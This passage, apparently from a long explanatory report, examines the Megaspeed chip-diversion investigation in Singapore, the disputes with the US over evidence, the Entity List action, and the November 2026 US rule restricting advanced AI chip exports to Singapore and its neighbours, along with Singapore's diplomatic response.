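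The accounts of the check itself conflict in some respects. According to the joint statement, BIS acted "in conjunction with Singaporean law enforcement officials", whereas MHA describes a US check and a separate police interview on the same day. If Singapore's police helped with the check, they must have known of it at least shortly beforehand. MHA may have meant only that Singapore learned of the US interest when BIS arranged the visit. The US also calls the check an "enforcement action", which is an odd term given that MHA says the check was voluntary.

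Neither government has published the result of the check. It was probably in Singapore, since the police interviewed Huang the same day. If so, the agents could have inspected Megaspeed's papers and questioned its chief executive, but they could not have seen the servers under investigation, which had gone to Malaysia.

The joint statement doesn't mention Supermicro or Singapore's requests, but it suggests a possible reason for the lack of help. The Justice Department was already running its own criminal investigation of Megaspeed when Singapore began pressing it in September 2025, and it announced the charges against Liaw six months later. Prosecutors often hold back evidence while building a case. *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang’s friend* (Gerut, 2026) adds that federal prosecutors in Manhattan are reportedly examining whether entities linked to Huang helped smuggle Supermicro hardware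 into China. If so, Singapore was asking for evidence important to the American case.

No US official has given this explanation publicly, but Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, came close to giving it. In AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026), she declined to speculate about the Justice Department and the FBI, but said that law enforcement agencies often have reasons for giving or withholding information. Days earlier, she had discussed the case in Washington with Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state. Her ministry said that both countries would keep communicating about Megaspeed, but did not disclose what either had agreed to provide.

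### Supermicro's reply

Supermicro rejected the complaint. It told Gerut that Megaspeed "is not, and has never been, a Supermicro customer". It also said it had "fully cooperated" with American and Taiwanese officials, had voluntarily given information to Singapore, and was "engaging with all requests" from the Singaporean authorities. "Engaging with" requests is a weaker claim than having "fully cooperated", because a company can engage with a request by asking questions about it or supplying part of what the police want. MHA could fairly call that limited cooperation.

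The denial about Megaspeed doesn't directly contradict MHA either. China Money Network says Supermicro supplied Megaspeed with servers, but MHA said only that information about Supermicro was relevant to the police investigations. Those investigations cover several companies, and prosecutors have already charged Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life over statements to Supermicro. Megaspeed might also have obtained Supermicro machines through a reseller, without being a direct customer. Supermicro's sales records or a clearer statement from MHA about which servers it meant could help settle this.

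### The Entity List action

On 23 November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, which names foreign companies and people subject to export restrictions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the rule requires a license for every item subject to US export regulations, and officials will deny applications by default. The department's stated reason is a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorized users or uses, but it does not claim in the rule that any diversion has happened.

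| Location in the rule | Companies listed |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Megaspeed International, Swiftdata, Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) |
| Malaysia | MSFusion, Speedmatrix, PT Megaspeed International |
| Thailand | Megaspeed (Thailand) |

Press reports call the other six "related" to Megaspeed, but Apex is a subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will use every legal means to protect its rights.

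The listing doesn't show that Singapore had enough evidence to prosecute, because the US needed only a risk of diversion, while a Singapore court would need proof of an offense under the country's fraud law. Even with that lower standard, the US didn't list Megaspeed until 17 months after the check there. The Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury, State and Defense departments had favored the listing for months. "Commerce has the pen," he said, according to Lotz's *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is accused of ignoring other officials' warnings about Megaspeed and was due to testify about Nvidia, according to CNA's *'Nothing to hide'* (2026).

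Hours after the listing, a reporter asked Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, whether the US had done enough to help. He replied, "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming," according to *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong Pei Ting, 2026). His answer was milder than MHA's complaint, perhaps because the two governments were by then discussing a way for the US to do its own enforcement. After 21 months, the government still could not say publicly who had used the chips that Megaspeed bought, and the prime minister said it was still talking to US authorities to find out.

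### Moving servers and renting their computing power

Chinese companies may have used the chips without bringing them into China. A customer in Shanghai can rent servers in a Malaysian data center, send data and instructions over the internet, and get back a trained AI model. The US chip controls described so far apply to where the hardware is sent and who buys it. Whether a rental breaks US rules depends on other factors, such as who the customer is and what the computing is for.

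This distinction matters especially for Megaspeed because renting out computing power is its ordinary business. If it declared that servers were going to Malaysia and then shipped them to China, it may have made a false declaration in Singapore. If the servers stayed in Malaysia and Chinese customers used them remotely, the declared destination was true, and prosecutors would need to prove some other lie, such as a false promise to a supplier about who the customers would be. MHA's statement is about the first possibility, since it refers to "physical servers" and whether they left Malaysia.

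There are some signs that Megaspeed rented out computing power. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) refers to billion-dollar prepayments linked to renting AI computing power. These payments would fit a rental business, but they don't show where the servers are. The claim that Megaspeed helped get $7.5 billion in chips to "Chinese businesses" is also ambiguous, because a Chinese business can use chips in another country.

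### Did Singapore let a suspect go?

Huang's departure has led some observers to say that Singapore "let someone go", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore did its part in this Nvidia chips controversy* (2026). The article defends the government and does not name the critics. Chee Wee Kiong, who wrote it, is probably the former top civil servant at Singapore's foreign ministry, so he may not be neutral. He argues that a country under the rule of law can't hold someone indefinitely just because a case has attracted attention abroad, and that Singapore is not to blame for failing to prove facts when others were unwilling or unable to supply the evidence.

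This seems right about the server declarations. The police kept Huang's passport for eight months while they looked for evidence, and MHA says they didn't find enough. The US government knew where she was from at least the day of the check, and the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation of her company. Neither government's statement mentions an American request to arrest her or hand her over.

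Chee overstates one part of the case when he writes that Singapore's authorities identified the suspicious transactions themselves. The government says the investigation began with an anonymous tip-off.

His argument is also weaker on what Huang told the police. Knowingly giving false information to a public servant can be a crime in Singapore. Her alleged falsehood was about her own role in a Singapore company, so the police probably needed less help from abroad to prove it, but they chose a warning over prosecution. MHA said the authorities had handled other cases similarly, but gave no examples. The prime minister said there was no basis for further prosecution, which is hard to reconcile with MHA's finding unless the police doubted they could prove it in court.

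The entry ban also makes it harder for the police to question Huang again while they are still investigating Megaspeed. Even in her absence, prosecutors could charge the company, as they charged the Aperia companies, but the executives in that case are in Singapore to answer for what they told suppliers. Huang and the six people still under investigation in the Megaspeed case are believed to be abroad.

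## US licensing by country and Singapore's response

The Entity List restricts named companies such as Megaspeed. The US has also written two rules that restrict exports of advanced AI chips by country, and both put Singapore in a restricted group. It never enforced the first, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The second took effect on 19 November 2026, and Singapore's government is still talking to US officials about how it will work.

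### The AI Diffusion Rule and Tier Two

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it as a tiered, worldwide licensing framework. Tier One, the US and 18 allies including Japan, Taiwan and the UK, could buy chips with few limits. Tier Three, which included China, Macau and other places under US arms embargoes, remained under existing restrictions. Tier Two covered nearly everyone else, including Singapore, Switzerland and Israel.

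Each Tier Two country had a ceiling equal to about 50,000 H100s for the three years to the end of 2027. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer a year, did not count toward it. Larger buyers could avoid the ceiling by becoming verified end users, which required passing a US government review and accepting security and reporting conditions. A Universal Verified End User had to come from a Tier One country and could keep no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one Tier Two country. A National Verified End User could come from a Tier Two country and had its own ceiling, which rose to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

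Jamus Lim asked in February 2025 whether the government was trying to move Singapore up to Tier One, and what Washington required for that. In the answer published by Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, Tan replied that Washington had not named any conditions for changing tiers. He didn't say whether Tier One was a goal. He said the objective was "adequate access to AI compute" for local and international companies, with US cloud companies operating as Universal Verified End Users and local companies applying for National Verified End User status. He was less worried about Singapore's own chip factories, which make older types of chip that the US controls don't cover.

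Balakrishnan said Singapore was "in good company with about 150 other countries" and that the rules were still open for comment, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He wouldn't discuss whether the number of chips was a constraint, to avoid compromising Singapore's negotiating position.

A rough calculation suggests that Singapore could have used up the ceiling in a little over a year. Nvidia's deliveries to Singapore were worth up to $351 million in the quarter to October 2024, which would buy about 11,700 H100s at an assumed $30,000 per chip. However, some of those chips went to the largest cloud companies, and the American companies among them could have bought outside the ceiling as Universal Verified End Users, so the limit would have affected local companies most.

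In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's lawyers note that industry and US allies had protested the rule, and that the government promised a replacement without settling its contents. Singapore kept asking for access in the meantime. That month, Gan Kim Yong said Singapore's talks with Washington covered high-end AI chips and tariffs on pharmaceuticals.

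### Pax Silica

Singapore signed the Pax Silica Declaration, a US-led statement on AI supply chains, in Washington on 12 December 2025. It was then the only Southeast Asian signatory, as Ang (2025) reported in *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*. The other signatories were Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US.

Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2025) called the Pax Silica Declaration non-binding and sent a senior civil servant, Chng Kai Fong, to the summit. The declaration's text, reproduced in *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025), affirms a "shared commitment" to prosperity, technological progress and economic security. Asia Society's *ASEAN hedges with Pax Silica* points to a more pointed aim, to "reduce coercive dependencies",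 and suggests that China is the implied source of the coercion.

In January 2026 the MP Louis Chua asked what Singapore was contributing, which companies were involved and what the targets were. The reply from MDDI (2026) named no contribution, company or target. By September, Singapore had also been invited to join the World AI Cooperation Organisation, proposed by China. MDDI (2026) said the government would consider it, and that one-to-one comparisons between such initiatives were not very meaningful. This fits Balakrishnan's policy of saying the same thing in Beijing and Washington. It also means Singapore had signed up to very little, and signing did not keep it off the US list eleven months later.

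### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule and contains two controls that matter for Singapore.

A BIS rule requires a license to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, re-export them there from elsewhere, or transfer them within those countries. The rule's summary says the countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the rule later calls the risk "unacceptable". The requirement doesn't apply to chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the US, as long as the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

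The other control applies to data centers worldwide. An exporter needs a license if it knows a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS calls this a logical extension of the existing license requirement for sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad. Officials will consider applications case by case. The control exempts the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use.

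Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. The main server version of the H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

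The threshold is about 95 servers with eight chips each. DeepSeek said it trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800s. Those chips have the same rating, so the threshold is a little over a third of that cluster. It takes about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, rated at about 36,000 each, to reach the threshold.

Splitting chips between sites doesn't necessarily avoid the control, because BIS adds two data centers together if an operator networks them to work as one. The control also covers changes of use, so a data center that buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company needs a license at that point, even if it had no part in the original export.

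Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. The rule took effect on publication, although Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reported that the whole rule would start after 90 days.

Garekar also wrote that until the new rule it was "not illegal" for data centers to provide computing power to Chinese technology companies. BIS seems to take a stricter view. Morrison Foerster's lawyers say the rule contains "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely. The disagreement could matter a lot to Megaspeed if Chinese customers rented its servers.

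### How the rule applies to companies in Singapore

An American cloud company still doesn't need a license under the five-country requirement to bring chips into its Singapore data center, if the exporter files the reports. But the data center control applies regardless of the company's nationality. If the company rents more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power to Chinese companies, the exporter needs a license, or the cloud company does if the rental starts later.

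For a Singapore-owned data center, the exporter needs a license even if every customer is a Singapore hospital or bank. The data center control also applies. According to Garekar, operators will have to check their clients' direct and indirect ownership to make sure that none is a front for a Chinese parent. Transferring the servers from one Singapore company to another now also requires a US license unless the recipient has a US parent, so the rule covers local resales that a supplier would never see.

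The five-country requirement depends on where chips go, so it doesn't cover most chips that are billed to Singapore but shipped elsewhere. If a Singapore company orders servers for a data center in Japan, the invoice address doesn't trigger the requirement. If the servers go to Malaysia, the exporter needs a license because Malaysia is on the list. In both cases the data center control still applies if enough of the computing power goes to Chinese companies. The five-country requirement therefore applies to few of the sales behind the 22% figure that first drew attention to Singapore, and mainly affects the much smaller number of chips that local companies use.

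### Singapore asks for "trusted access"

Within hours of the announcement on 16 November, MDDI and the Ministry of Energy, Trade and Industry (METI), the renamed trade ministry, issued a joint statement. They said they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies, and asking US authorities about its scope and about "trusted access for Singapore companies". They did not criticize the rule, and they repeated that Singapore doesn't condone companies using the country to get around other countries' laws.

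Ng (2026), in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, reported that Josephine Teo made the same request in San Francisco on 17 November, this time for "legitimate businesses". She said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still setting up in Singapore. This is encouraging for the country as a place to do business, but it is weak evidence about local companies' chip supply, since all three have American parent companies.

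She met Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, on the same day. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that they discussed "consistent and clear rules" for legitimate trade, and that the two countries agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for access. The ministry's account mentions no exemption or faster licensing.

Asked about the rule in Manila that day, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said he expected "some impact" on transshipment, which Singapore could manage. He was more concerned about chips for companies and data centers in Singapore.

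The rule's first practical effect may have been broader than the rule. On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told server makers to stop shipping to Singapore and the three other Southeast Asian countries on the list. Dell and Supermicro had passed this on to buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026), which said it was unclear whether the halt was temporary while the companies worked out how to comply. Gan said the next day that the government had not confirmed the report.

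### Letting America do its own enforcement

In Manila, the prime minister offered to facilitate US checks on how companies in Singapore use their chips, as the government had done at Megaspeed in June 2025. A week later in Canberra, he said Singapore was working with Washington on sharing information and on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", as quoted by the reporter Wong Pei Ting.

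The proposal suits Singapore's legal position because American officials could do the checks themselves, with Singapore's permission, and Singapore's agencies would not enforce US controls. The prime minister didn't say whether companies would have to admit the inspectors, what records they would have to show, or what would happen if they refused. The Megaspeed check was voluntary. A compulsory version might need new powers in Singapore law. It would also raise the question of whether Chinese inspectors could have the same access, because ministers have promised to treat all trading partners alike.

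AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026) paraphrases the prime minister as also saying that Singapore would ensure businesses complied with other countries' export controls. This is probably a loose paraphrase, because it would be a large change from Tan's position and is hard to reconcile with the prime minister's quoted words, "We do not enforce America's export controls."

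Inspections would work best for hardware that is supposed to be in Singapore, since an inspector can count the servers and compare serial numbers. They would help less with servers that have gone to Malaysia, where Singapore's inspectors can't reach them, and the prime minister acknowledged that Singapore doesn't have full information on where chips end up. They would also help less with remote use, which inspectors can't detect by looking at the servers. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said at a briefing on 1 December, "Knowing where a chip is installed answers only half the question." To find out who can use it from abroad, inspectors would need customer contracts, ownership records and probably usage logs.

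Gan's remarks of 27 November suggest the government may also change its own rules. He said Singapore was reviewing how to strengthen its regulations and monitoring so that it would not become a conduit for illegal trade (Lim, 2026, *Singapore has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts*). He added that the existing system was already quite comprehensive and that the government had not decided what new measures would look like. This is still a shift from March 2025, when Shanmugam said the issue was not with the law. Gan also repeated the government's complaint from the Megaspeed case that it needs evidence from other countries.

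### The case for listing Singapore, and the objections

The US case is that controls on individual companies come too late. BIS could put Megaspeed on the Entity List only after the company had bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. A license requirement would make the exporter identify the buyer before anything ships. It would also produce written statements about end users, which could help Singapore's prosecutors if a buyer lied.

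Some physical evidence of a regional problem comes from Indonesia. Officials there raided the office of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested, and found server racks without their AI chips, according to Ang (2026) in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. Ang infers that the chips were never installed there, but someone could also have removed them later. Malaysia's trade ministry said on 13 November that it was checking whether chips brought into the country had since left it. If a company can move goods or contracts between neighboring countries, a license requirement for Malaysia alone would encourage buyers to use Singapore or Thailand, which is a reason to list several countries together.

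By contrast, the exemption depends on a company's nationality. Garekar describes the result as a "two-tier" environment, with strict licensing for local and other non-American operators and an exemption for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A plausible justification is that BIS can punish an American parent company directly. But American ownership does not guarantee compliance. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American company, over servers worth far more than those in Singapore's fraud case. The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, whatever its security value.

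Another objection is that Singapore has been more cooperative than its place on the list implies. Garekar (2026) reported in *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* that Helberg was "very impressed" with Singapore's cooperation and wanted it to shape the standard for trusted data centers. However, Helberg works for the State Department, and he referred questions about investigations to the Commerce and Justice departments. Cooperating after a complaint is also different from preventing diversion.

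The rule also puts pressure on Singapore to enforce foreign controls, which it refuses to do. BIS warns that it will monitor countries that "tolerate evasion", and lists import restrictions, further chip licensing and a lower status under US export controls as possible consequences. The rule's summary doesn't define toleration. Singapore could reasonably argue that it doesn't tolerate evasion because it prosecutes fraud and admits inspectors, but Washington will decide. A truthfully declared shipment to China that breaks only US law would be an awkward case for both governments.

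Helberg said that "trustworthy entities" would keep their access to American technology. The rule already largely provides this for companies with US parents. Access for Singapore-owned companies depends on how BIS handles their suppliers' license applications and whether Singapore's talks with Kessler produce anything more specific. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.
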